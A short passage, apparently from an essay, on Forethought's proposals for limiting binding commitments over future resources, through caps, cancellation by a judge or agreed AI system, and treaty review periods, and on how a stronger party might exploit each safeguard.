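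Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10 per cent, and letting a judge or an agreed AI system cancel bargains that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. Treaties could expire or come up for review, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 could after thirty years. Each safeguard also gives a stronger party a way out. It could claim that the original terms were a mistake, or spend the last years before a review building strength. A clause that let either side cancel would help the winner most, so the power to cancel would have to belong to someone the winner didn't control.
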